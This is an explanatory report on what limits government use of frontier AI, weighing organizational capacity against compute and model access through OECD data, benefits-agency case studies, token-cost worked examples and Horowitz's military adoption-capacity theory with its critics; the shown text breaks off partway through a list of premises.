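# What limits government use of frontier AI: organizational capacity, compute and model access

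## What it takes for a government to use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies build such models, and the same model can summarize a file, draft a letter, write software or answer questions about a statute. Governments buy them for office work that private firms also do, and for jobs that only a state does, such as deciding benefit claims. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries in its survey used AI in at least one area of government, but only 64% used generative AI, which produces text or images, for at least one purpose. They used it mostly to help officials draft and search. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, and neither the United States nor Germany took part.

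People disagree about why government use remains so limited. Some blame the state's own organization, meaning its budgets, staff, rules and old computer systems. Others point to scarce computing power and companies' ability to withdraw their models, or to the limits that law and public consent place on the state. Comparing these explanations requires knowing what an agency has to do between buying a model and getting useful results from it, and what resources each step uses.

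### Training, inference and tokens

A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changing the numbers until the network predicts text well. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Both use compute, the computing power of specialized chips, but the developer trains a given model once, while every request uses more compute for inference. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. An agency that rents a model uses compute for inference and pays for training only through the price.

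Vendors measure inference in tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions and attached documents, and output tokens are the answer. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI modelled an ordinary request as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For agents, programs in which a model takes many steps on its own, it assumed 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for the same 1,000 output tokens.

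Long inputs need more computing capacity than their length suggests. The chips first process the whole input and store intermediate results in memory. Then they produce the answer one token at a time, rereading those results for each one. Epoch AI estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could together have produced about 20 billion output tokens a second from a large open model with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Output falls by a factor of about 40 when the input is 16 times longer. This matters to agencies that handle benefit files, because the files are long.

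### Three routes to a model

Model access is the legal and practical ability to use a given model, and an agency can get it in three ways.

The quickest way for a government to use a frontier model is through a vendor subscription. Staff log in to a product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT, and the vendor runs the model on machines that it owns or rents. The agency needs a contract and user accounts but no chips of its own. However, the vendor decides which version staff get and how much they may use, and it can end the service.

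A government cloud hosts the model in an environment that meets the state's security rules, where the agency's own software can call it. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT Gov, which US agencies can deploy within their existing Microsoft cloud. This route takes more engineering than a subscription, but it lets the agency connect the model to records that it could not send to a public website. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, 26 had cloud capacity suited to AI.

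The last route is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on machines they choose. The OECD lists its attractions as control over data, room to adapt the model to local language and procedure, and less dependence on one vendor. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap may be much wider for an agency, because the strongest open models are very large. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI used for its estimates, takes up about 500 gigabytes of chip memory even when compressed, and only 13 of the 36 OECD governments reported using specialized AI chips.

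Data security requirements may leave an agency with a small model, as happened at Colorado's unemployment insurance office. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drafting tool that the researchers built with the office. The office required all claims data to stay inside its own secure environment, which ruled out the hosted frontier models. The team instead adapted a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, on a single Nvidia chip. The secure environment was itself in a cloud, so the second and third routes can overlap.

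### Six steps from contract to checked results

A hypothetical agency with 10,000 staff pays unemployment and disability benefits. Its managers want caseworkers to use a frontier model to read claim files and draft letters.

**The contract.** Officials choose a route and a vendor and settle the terms: the price, the daily token allowance, who may see the data, whether the vendor may train on it, and what happens when the vendor retires a model. Few agencies have bought anything quite like this before. Only 21 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey offered their agencies central support for buying AI, and the OECD warns that contracts made without it may omit audit rights or a way to exit.

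**Security approval.** The security office examines the system around the model, including where text is sent, who can log in and what the logs keep. In the US, the formal approval is called an authorization to operate. Suppose the example agency's security office approves the tool for letters and summaries of routine claims but not for medical records. Staff can then legally use it for the approved work.

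**Connection to case data.** Until engineers link the model to the case system, a caseworker can only ask it general questions or paste in text by hand. In its evaluation of a Copilot trial, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026), which pays state pensions and working-age benefits, describes a paid version that could search departmental data and a free version that could not. It gave the free version to all staff in April 2025. Connecting a model to old case systems is slow because engineers have to build an interface that the software wasn't designed to have and carry over the rules about who may open which file. In a 2026 survey of US federal leaders by the accounting firm EY, reported by the trade news outlet MeriTalk, 48% named integration with existing IT as a major barrier and 44% named shortages of skills and training.

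**Staff training.** Caseworkers have to learn what to ask, what the tool gets wrong and which cases they must keep out of it. In the OECD survey, 32 of 36 countries had some AI training for officials, but only 13 taught the use of AI in public services specifically. Most users in the DWP trial taught themselves by trial and error or learned from colleagues, and they asked for training that fitted their roles.

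**Redesigned work.** So far, each caseworker does the old job with a new tool. Vaintrob distinguishes this use of assistants by individuals from a deeper kind of adoption, in which an institution changes its processes around AI. In the invented agency, this could mean that an agent reads each claim on the day it arrives, spots missing evidence and drafts questions for the claimant, so that the caseworker opens a complete file a week later. Magesh and colleagues suggest something close to this for Colorado, where they trace most delay to rounds of questions between claimants and caseworkers. The redesign would need new forms, new rules on who signs a decision, and probably new job descriptions. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that the benefits of public-sector AI depend more on such changes in routine and structure than on installing the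 software. The article synthesizes other people's work and has no new data, so it shows what scholars of digital government think but not how large the effect is. The UK department had not gone this far by April 2026. The minister Andrew Western (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*, a written answer to Parliament, stated that it was not using generative AI to help people directly in making claims.

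**Checking results.** Someone has to compare the tool's output with correct decisions, both before and after launch. Skipping this step did harm with an older technology. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a fraud-detection model that falsely accused more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000, as Magesh and colleagues recount. Only 14 of the 36 OECD governments required a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audited systems afterwards. Checking also happens on a smaller scale each day, when a caseworker reads and corrects each draft. In Colorado, caseworkers sent the model's draft on unedited only 22% of the time.

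### Bureaucratic, financial and talent capacity

Most of what these steps demand falls under organizational capacity, a state's ability to turn a tool it can obtain into regular work. It has three parts, and an agency can be strong in one and weak in another. (Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, an account of which states take up military innovations, similarly separates money from the ability to reorganize.)

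Bureaucratic capacity is the ability to make decisions and carry them out across an organization. In the invented agency, a test of this capacity is whether the security office, the lawyers and the owners of the case system can agree in two months to let the model read routine claims, or whether they pass the request around for two years.

Financial capacity requires both money and the ability to commit it in the right form and at the right time, and AI bills fit poorly into annual budgets. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as software agents on 500 programming problems, four times each. With the same model and the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The models' advance estimates of their own token use were usually too low, and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. A finance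 officer who must set next year's spending therefore has little basis for an estimate, and the OECD lists high or uncertain costs among the obstacles that governments report.

Talent capacity is the supply of people who can do the work. They include engineers who can link a model to a thirty-year-old case system and caseworkers who notice when a summary leaves out a claimant's second job. The think tank Brookings lists workforce constraints, procurement, funding and a risk-averse culture as obstacles for US federal agencies, so a shortage in any of the three parts can hold an agency back.

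| Step | Compute it uses | Organizational capacity it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | None, but it sets the allowance | Financial, bureaucratic |
| Security approval | Next to none | Bureaucratic |
| Connection to case data | Little at first; longer inputs ever after | Talent, bureaucratic |
| Staff training | Little | Talent, and money to cover time away from cases |
| Redesigned work | A great deal, if agents do whole tasks | Bureaucratic |
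| Checking of results | Some, for repeated test runs | Talent |

The first four steps therefore need little compute. Demand grows with daily use, and rises steeply once an agency hands whole tasks to the model.

### Access, pilot, regular use and improved results

Reports of government "adoption" conflate four things. Staff have access when they are permitted and able to open the tool. A pilot gives a limited group temporary access so that the agency can learn from it. Regular use means staff use the tool in their ordinary work after the project team has left. Improved results means the public gets something better than it otherwise would have, such as faster decisions or fewer wrongful refusals. An agency can achieve any of the first three without improving results.

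In its trial, DWP issued 3,549 licences between October 2024 and March 2025, all to central office staff and none to staff in its Jobcentres, who deal with claimants. Most users opened the tool daily or weekly. The department compared their survey answers with those of staff without licences and estimated that the tool saved users 19 minutes a day. However, the licences went to volunteers and nominated colleagues, and both the time saved and the quality of work were the staff's own estimates. The trial is decent evidence of use among keen head office staff, but it doesn't show whether claimants received their benefits sooner.

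Staff may also make little use of a tool that works. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, tested a chatbot for people who help others claim US benefits. In a randomized trial with 125 caseworkers, seeing the chatbot's answers raised accuracy on hypothetical client questions by an estimated 40%. The team then gave the chatbot to 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County to use at work for 14 weeks. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took part in training and managers kept encouraging them. This fits the view that organization matters, although sites that liked the tool from the start may have both used it more and put more effort into training and encouragement.

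In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues had eight caseworkers draft follow-up questions on old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds a case, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts were assisted showed no overall preference for the assisted ones. They did tend to prefer both the model's unedited drafts and the caseworkers' unassisted drafts to the questions the office had originally sent. The participants may have been better than average, or more careful because they were in a trial. A before-and-after comparison alone would have credited the tool with an improvement that came largely from the people and the setting.

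Results from eight caseworkers using a small model do not establish what effect a frontier model would have in the same office. Quality did rise for the two caseworkers who said the tool often showed them something they had missed. But few governments have even this much evidence. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey had measured the impact of any AI use case, while half said they based adoption decisions on evidence of savings. Without such measurement, an agency cannot tell which pilots to expand, and the OECD sees this as one reason so many remain pilots.

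### Which limit binds

Organizational capacity, compute and model access are each in short supply somewhere. The binding limit at a given moment is the constraint that, if loosened while the others stayed the same, would increase use. If an agency doubles its compute and its staff complete no more tasks with AI, compute was not the binding limit, even if chips are scarce elsewhere.

The invented agency can serve as a worked example; every figure in it is made up. Its daily demand for tokens is

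staff × share who use the tool × tasks per user × share of tasks cleared for AI × tokens per task.

An agency has 10,000 staff, and 25% of them use its AI tool. Each of those 2,500 people handles 20 tasks a day, and the agency has cleared 30% of tasks for AI, so they use the tool for 15,000 tasks a day. At 20,000 tokens a task (about two of Epoch AI's ordinary requests), they need 300 million tokens a day. The contract supplies 1 billion, so 700 million go unused and doubling the supply would not increase use. The limit is organizational, because the number of AI tasks would double if another 2,500 staff used the tool or if the agency cleared 60% of tasks instead of 30%.

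Now suppose the same staff hand the same tasks to agents, at 200,000 tokens a task. Demand rises to 3 billion tokens a day. The supply covers 5,000 of the 15,000 tasks, so compute is the limit. Each extra billion tokens would let the agency finish 5,000 more tasks, while more training or quicker approvals would only lengthen the queue.

A tenfold rise in token use follows from how agents work, because an agent sends the model the whole history so far at every round. If an agent starts with a claim file of 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 tokens of notes and search results in each of 12 rounds, the model reads 11,000 tokens in the first round, 22,000 in the last and 198,000 altogether. Bai and colleagues measured a far bigger jump in programming, where agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several rounds. That ratio will not carry over to benefit claims, because software projects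 contain much more text to search, but a factor of ten is modest beside it. The invented agency with its agents would need 300,000 tokens a day per member of staff, which is also far below the heaviest corporate use. By the figures in Epoch AI's account, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or over 20 million a day each.

Other changes move the limit too:

| Invented case | AI tasks a day | Tokens per task | Daily demand | Binding limit, at a supply of 1 billion |
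|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 25% of staff | 15,000 | 20,000 | 300 million | Organization |
| Assistant, all staff | 60,000 | 20,000 | 1.2 billion | Compute, narrowly |
| Agents, 25% of staff | 15,000 | 200,000 | 3 billion | Compute |
| Agents, 25% of staff, only 5% of tasks cleared | 2,500 | 200,000 | 500 million | Organization |

In the second row, an agency that solved all its organizational problems would reach its token allowance even without using AI agents. In the last row, organizational capacity may again be the limit, because agents act with less supervision than assistants and a cautious agency may approve them for fewer tasks.

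Supplying 1 billion tokens a day takes little hardware. On Epoch AI's figures, a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips could process the agency's 300 million tokens in about a minute and a half, and the 3 billion in about a quarter of an hour. An agency that runs short has therefore usually used up its contract allowance, or the part of the vendor's capacity that its security office has approved. If the vendor would sell more but the agency has no budget line for it, the shortage is financial, and so organizational. Compute is the limit in the strict sense when the agency cannot get more at a price it could reasonably pay. Timing also matters, because a billion tokens a day supplied evenly around the clock provides only 333 million in an eight-hour working day, barely more than the assistants need.

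If 30% of tasks are cleared for AI, the limit on the other 70% may be bureaucratic or legal. More reviewers could help if those tasks are waiting for a security review, but not if a statute requires a human to decide them.

The main limit on an agency's use can therefore change as each task takes more tokens, even if the agency's skill and the world's supply of chips stay the same. In this example, the limit changes at about 67,000 tokens per task, when 15,000 tasks use up the billion tokens. Unused licences from the years of chat assistants are good evidence that organizational capacity was the limit then, but much weaker evidence that it limits an agency that gives whole cases to AI agents.

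## The view that organizational capacity sets the limit

Two states can own the same technology and get very different results from it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, built a general theory on that observation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the internal capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. He applied the theory to AI in 2018. Writers on civilian government have since reached similar conclusions by studying government IT projects.

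### Money and the ability to reorganize

Adoption-capacity theory covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading armed forces fight. A new weapon alone does not qualify. Carrier warfare, for example, requires a carrier, pilots who can land on it, crews who can launch aircraft in quick succession, and admirals willing to build a fleet around it. An innovation reaches what Horowitz calls its demonstration point when the first user reveals what it can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states then decide whether to adopt it, counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

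Horowitz explains their success or failure by two demands that each innovation makes. Financial intensity is the amount of resources a state has to mobilize to acquire it. The cost of each unit matters most, and a technology with civilian uses counts as less financially intense than a purely military one. Organizational capital is the stock of doctrine, education and training that lets an organization change itself. In business, as the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's book explains, analysts can estimate it by subtracting a firm's physical assets from its stock market value. Armies have no share price, so Horowitz relies on three indicators:

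- Critical task focus is how an organization defines its job. Organizations that define it by a goal adapt more easily than those that define it by a method. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), gives the example of the US Army in Vietnam, whose attachment to overwhelming firepower made it harder to take up counterinsurgency methods.
- Experimentation is the organization's commitment to trying out disruptive ideas. For armed forces, Horowitz reads it from budgets.
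- Organizational age is the time since the last regime change or major lost war. Older organizations accumulate people who can veto a change and people whose standing depends on the old way of working.

The two demands work as separate thresholds. If an innovation requires financial resources *F* and organizational capital *C*, a state with resources *f* and organizational capital *c* adopts it successfully only if *f* ≥ *F* and *c* ≥ *C*. A rich state that falls short on *C* can buy the equipment and still fail to use it well, and more money will not help unless the state spends it on changing the organization. Likewise, a state with a highly flexible military cannot adopt aircraft carriers if it cannot afford them. Horowitz estimates *C* from the organizational capital of the state that adopted first.

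The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg sets out the combinations in his MIT lecture slides. Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security* (2024), gives these predictions:

| Financial intensity | Organizational capital required | Predicted spread | Likely effect on power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small and short-lived | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Favours existing powers | Nuclear weapons |
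| Low | High | Medium | Threatens existing powers | Blitzkrieg, suicide terrorism |
| High | High | Slow | Large and lasting | Carrier warfare |

The third row is the most relevant to government use of AI. If a technology is cheap but hard to absorb, Horowitz expects the wealthiest states to struggle to adopt it, because their bureaucracies are the least flexible. It would then be normal for a rich government to use less AI than it can buy.

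### How the theory fits its cases

Horowitz tested the theory on cases that differ in both demands. The battlefleet of the early twentieth century, built around all-big-gun battleships like Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*, rates as medium on both. The new ships so outclassed the old ones that every navy had to start over. According to Albert Chavez's review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz argues that this helped Germany gain on Britain, because the Germans had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

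Carrier warfare is demanding on both counts. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at battleship warfare and first used carriers to launch planes that spotted for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Most other states did not try, and instead dropped out of the naval contest, relied on the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at lower cost. The British case fits the organizational view well because Britain had the ships, the money and a head start.

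The weak point of this case is Horowitz's threshold for success. The reviewer for the *Yale Review of International Studies* points out that he seems to require something close to an American carrier group, so France, with its smaller nuclear-powered *Charles de Gaulle*, counts as a failure. A graded measure would count France as nearly successful. Claims that a government has "adopted" AI also depend on where the threshold is set.

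Nuclear weapons cost a great deal, but a state needs little reorganization to benefit from them, and even a crude bomb confers enormous power. Horowitz holds that cost has always restrained their spread and that many states able to build them chose American protection instead. He also expects more states to build them as knowledge spreads and costs fall. The Yale reviewer doubts that capacity explains much here. North Korea built a bomb despite having one of the world's poorest economies, and South Korea gave up its programme once the United States extended its nuclear protection. On this reading, states that badly want the weapon find a way to get it. Adoption-capacity theory addresses whether states can adopt an innovation and explains little about how much they want it.

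### Inability or lack of interest

Suicide terrorism was the only one of these cases with enough actors for a statistical test. It also shows the clearest gap between price and difficulty. A bomb might cost $150, so almost any group should be able to afford one, but a group that adopts the tactic has to change how it recruits and trains, and it loses people with each attack. Horowitz therefore expected young groups to adopt the tactic and older ones with settled methods to avoid it. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA, both founded before the modern tactic appeared in Lebanon in the early 1980s, never adopted it.

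Horowitz started with a list of 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. In his simplest model, each additional year of organizational age lowered the odds of adoption by about 6%, or about 5% with controls for motive, region and links to Al Qaeda. In a further model, the pattern held only among religiously motivated groups. For these groups, the estimated probability of adoption was 50–60% in the first five years, 27% by year fifteen and 15% by year twenty-two. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5%, and the decline with age was not statistically significant. Horowitz's explanation is that religious networks carried the practical knowledge from group to group, and that young groups were best placed to use it.

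Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case and concluded that it did not support the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli responded. The dispute matters beyond terrorism because it concerns whether a failure to adopt an innovation shows a lack of capacity.

Horowitz measured each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group founded in 1983 would score 23 and one founded in 2005 would score 1, even if each had lasted a single year. Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that this number measures when a group began, not how bureaucratic it had become. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those groups may have been more flexible than older ones, or they may have formed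 because they already wanted to use the tactic.

The critics also thought size was a better sign of rigidity than age, because the management research that Horowitz drew on discussed the troubles of large firms at length. They took his theory to imply that larger groups would be less likely to adopt, but when they sorted groups into four size bands, they found that size had no effect or made adoption more likely. Horowitz answered that size was irrelevant to his theory and that the bands were too coarse. The critics replied by citing a 2010 footnote in which he had suggested that size might well reduce adoption but that the data to test this were missing.

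Gilli and Gilli's most serious objection is that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in the tactic. He therefore counted each of the 192 groups that did not adopt it as evidence of incapacity, though some may not have wanted it. They measured the incentive to adopt it by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting, reasoning that a well-protected enemy is harder to hit by ordinary means. With that control, the effect of a group's age was no longer significant at the 5% level in seven of nine models, and groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt the tactic.

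Horowitz objected that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, so counting tanks is the wrong measure, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001, before the tactic's most prominent decade. Both are fair complaints about the proxy, but they do not make the original test valid. He also restated his core prediction as a contrast between groups founded before and after 1981, and ran new models, one of which excluded groups that had disappeared before 1987. But groups founded later also had more examples to copy, so, as the critics argue, the founding date may measure exposure to the tactic rather than flexibility.

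The critics have the stronger argument. They accept that organization matters for other innovations, and cite their own work on the obstacles to drone warfare, but the only large statistical test of the theory does not separate inability to adopt an innovation from lack of interest in it. In 2010, answering a question on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz said the effect on terrorist groups held "at a conceptual level" and treated whether there was enough evidence to observe it as a separate question. The remaining evidence is a small number of case histories, which are persuasive about particular navies.

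The Yale reviewer also warns that the reasoning can become circular, with a state said to have organizational capacity because it adopted the innovation, and to have adopted the innovation because it had the capacity. Horowitz knew of the problem and insisted on measuring capacity as it stood just before the innovation appeared. Writers on AI in government often skip that step. If the only evidence that a ministry lacks capacity is that it makes little use of AI, the lack of capacity cannot explain the low use.

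### What changes when the innovation is AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) warned that his theory needed adapting before anyone applied it to AI. Carriers and atomic bombs are specific systems, but AI has uses in almost every kind of work, so he compared it to electricity and the combustion engine. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task such as recognizing images. He judged that no military had yet used AI in a way that counted as a military innovation. His comparison fits today's frontier models better than the narrow systems of 2018, because a single frontier model serves many purposes.

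Horowitz counted the cost of computing as part of financial intensity, which is half of his theory. More complex algorithms need more hardware to train, which raises the barrier to entry. If that hardware stays out of reach for companies in most countries, he expected AI to spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and he thought the richest states might pull further ahead. If computing becomes cheap, many countries can adopt AI quickly. Under his theory, a shortage of compute can therefore stop adoption, so the theory doesn't support the claim that compute is unimportant.

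He expected a trained algorithm to need far less computing power than training did, so that the hardware barrier would largely disappear once training was over. This assumption has held up poorly. A single request still needs far less computing power than training, but the cost of inference adds up, especially when agents take on whole tasks. For frontier models, financial intensity therefore includes a running cost that grows with use.

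Horowitz then compared two ways the technology might develop. If the AI that armies need comes mostly from civilian companies, it should spread fast, because firms sell it abroad and rivals copy it. Being first would bring only a brief advantage, and the major powers would all have the technology but differ in how well they used it. His example is the Battle of France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and the Germans won by combining them in a new way.

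If the most valuable military uses of AI have no civilian counterpart, AI should spread more slowly and the first adopters should keep their lead for longer. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed may be one such use. Even where a civilian equivalent exists, as with image recognition, an army has to protect its version against jamming and deception. Slower spread would mean fewer competitors, but they would still need to reorganize. Horowitz considered the leading military power most at risk, because an organization that believes it is ahead has trouble making the case for change.

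Two American programmes show how Horowitz thought organizational resistance would vary. Project Maven, begun in 2017, used algorithms to analyse drone video. It threatened no one's career and changed little about how the services worked, so he expected it to be relatively easy to adopt. The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy declined to develop it into an armed aircraft and spent the money on a drone that refuels piloted planes. Horowitz attributed this to bureaucratic resistance to a machine that might displace high-status pilots. He gives little evidence about the Navy's reasons, and a refuelling drone may have been the more useful purchase. His distinction is still useful, because an agency can add a summarizing tool without changing who has authority, but it can't hand a caseworker's decision to an AI agent without changing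 that.

Frontier models began as commercial products, so an agency that rents one faces a low financial barrier, and its organizational barrier depends on how much of its work it wants to change. Light use by individual staff belongs in the first row of the table, where spread is fast, and redesigned work belongs in the third, where large old organizations do badly. A state that insists on training its own frontier model faces high barriers of both kinds. Horowitz's framework also does not easily account for a supplier that refuses to sell. His two scenarios cover products that spread through the market and secrets that rivals have to steal or reinvent, but a company or a foreign government can also withdraw a product that is otherwise on open sale.

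### Skills outside the organization

Horowitz explains adoption by factors inside the adopting organization. The Yale reviewer notes that his indicators leave out something as basic as workforce education. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes workforce education central to his account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, improve over a long time and find uses across the economy. Ding argues that countries gain more by spreading such a technology through many ordinary sectors than by dominating the new industry, for example by making the best chips or dyes, though the opposite view is common. In Ding's account, countries spread the technology by training large numbers of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Germany led the world in chemicals before the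 First World War, but the United States spread new machinery more widely and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers across more of its economy, helped by a larger supply of people trained in software.

With Allan Dafoe, Ding applied the same idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), a study of electricity. They found that electricity's military effects were broad, slow to arrive and in many cases indirect. Electricity gave armies the radio, and it also made the factories that supplied them more productive. Armies that could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry gained most. On this view, an army that bought the best generators would have gained little from them if its country had few electricians to recruit.

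A government adopting AI therefore doesn't fully control its own organizational capacity. An agency can shorten its approval process, but it can't increase the number of software engineers in the national labour market, where it competes with companies that pay more. Horowitz noted in 2018 that higher private-sector salaries might oblige armed forces to turn to commercial firms for AI.

The theory's evidence comes from a few long historical episodes, and it tries to explain national economic growth, which depends on much besides government. Electricity took decades to spread partly because factories had to be rebuilt around it, whereas staff can use a chat assistant through software they already have. The historical delay is therefore a better guide to how long it takes to redesign work around AI than to how quickly assistants spread.

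Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a much-cited article on business innovation, connects skills and organization more directly. It defines a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends on what the firm already knows, so research spending keeps a firm able to understand other people's discoveries as well as producing new products. Early neglect is hard to undo because a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see which opportunities are good, and so have less reason to invest again.

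The analogy with government is close in one respect. Most US federal IT work is outsourced, according to Ann Lewis, who writes for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Her *AI in government* (2026) argues that agencies tend to let vendors define the problem as well as supply the solution, and that vendors define it to suit themselves. An agency without its own engineers has lost the knowledge it needs to notice this. But Cohen and Levinthal studied industrial firms that compete for profit. A benefits agency that falls behind does not go out of business, so it has less pressure to catch up and more time to do so.

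### The argument about governments today

The most pessimistic version of the organizational view comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Vaintrob argues that the US federal government is falling further behind companies in its use of AI, and that the gap will probably widen. She notes that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to mention AI-related work, and that public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans. These are indirect signs, since a government that buys AI from contractors would advertise few AI jobs even if it used AI heavily. Use is also very uneven within the government, with the Department of Defense accounting for 70–90% of federal AI contracts.

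She lists several causes, including scarce technical talent, convoluted procurement, insufficient funding, old IT systems, high security needs, and records that are sensitive, scattered or still on paper. Staff also have little to gain from trying something new and much to lose if it fails. Most of these problems are older than AI. She also lists burdensome legal requirements, which belong to a different explanation, and counts early access to the best models among companies' lasting advantages. So even the Forethought argument does not rest on organizational capacity alone.

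Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because the old obstacles persist while organizations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next generation, so differences in absorptive capacity compound. She also argues that a government that is always two years behind stays the same distance behind if capability grows by the same amount each year, but that the distance doubles every year if capability does. Starting from 1, the frontier reaches 4 after two years and 8 after three, while the government reaches 1 and then 2, so the gap grows from 3 to 6. The ratio stays at four to one. Whether the government is losing ground therefore depends on whether its task is to match companies' tools or to cope with their effects. Vaintrob is concerned with both, since the same government has to regulate the companies.

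Vaintrob accepts that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if adoption became a top national priority or if the government took more direct control of AI development. But a sudden change of priority would also be risky. In one scenario, agencies move slowly for years while pressure builds. Then a crisis or a new administration makes AI urgent, and they install powerful systems with little testing and few staff who understand them. By then the systems are more capable and autonomous, so mistakes do more harm. Fewer companies may be selling them, which would leave the government with less bargaining power. Vaintrob therefore wants steady adoption now. She wants agencies to hire engineers, fast-track vetted products and accept one another's security approvals, and she wants outside experts ready to join the government in an emergency.

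If a crisis can make an agency adopt AI in months, a strict version of the organizational view is hard to defend, because the agency could have used AI earlier. Either low organizational capacity had prevented only careful use, or the agency's leaders had not wanted AI enough. It is more defensible to claim that low organizational capacity forces an agency to choose between using AI slowly and using it badly.

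Lewis makes a closely related argument but focuses more on routine administration than on catastrophe. She holds that the main barrier is the structure and habits of government, particularly excessive risk management, rigid hierarchy and separate offices that do not share problems. Her example is the Office of Personnel Management, which processes the pensions of US federal employees and keeps paper records underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. The office could use AI to extract data from scanned files, but retirees would wait almost as long if someone still had to find and carry the paper.

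AI can speed up the work on a case, but not the time the case spends waiting. Suppose a hypothetical case takes 60 days, of which 50 are spent waiting for paper and signatures and 10 on reading and data entry. A tool that made the reading and data entry ten times faster would cut the total to 51 days, and one that did them instantly would still leave 50. To shorten the wait, the office has to change who must sign and where the records are kept, and for that it needs authority more than software.

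The case is hypothetical in Lewis's account too, and it concerns results more than use. Staff might run every file through the tool every day, and the retirees would hardly notice. Her argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why AI may disappoint than of why governments use so little of it.

Her stronger point about use concerns financial incentives. Federal budgeting rules often prevent an agency from keeping what it saves, and large project budgets come with deadlines and legal penalties that encourage it to spend the full amount. She argues that the government rarely saw the savings when computing moved to the cloud and infrastructure became cheaper. Such an agency has little reason to look for an AI tool that halves its costs, however capable its staff. Low use may therefore reflect a lack of interest rather than inability, a distinction that also caused trouble for Horowitz's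 test.

Lewis also answers the objection that AI will soon be good enough to make institutions' weaknesses irrelevant. She thinks this is very far off, because somebody still has to decide what the system may see, which office's rules prevail and who is responsible for mistakes. Some of this depends on how good the models are, and they have improved quickly since she wrote in January 2026, but authority and accountability depend much less on model quality.

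### The argument, premise by premise

Together, these writers support the conclusion that a government would use frontier AI more, and better, by improving its own organization than by buying more compute or getting access to more models. That conclusion depends on six premises, and four of them need evidence that the theories do not provide.

1. **Governments can obtain frontier models at a price they can pay.** This is largely true of office assistants in rich countries allied with the United States. Lewis notes that generative AI increasingly comes inside software that agencies have already authorized. It is less clearly true of classified military networks, of agents that consume many tokens, and of states that American companies or the US government will not supply.

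2. **Regular use requires new skills, usable data and changed routines.** Horowitz's naval cases and Ding's economic history support this, and so does the falling use of the chatbot that Los Angeles caseworkers received. The requirement is small when an official asks an assistant to shorten a memo and large when an agent handles a claim from start to finish.

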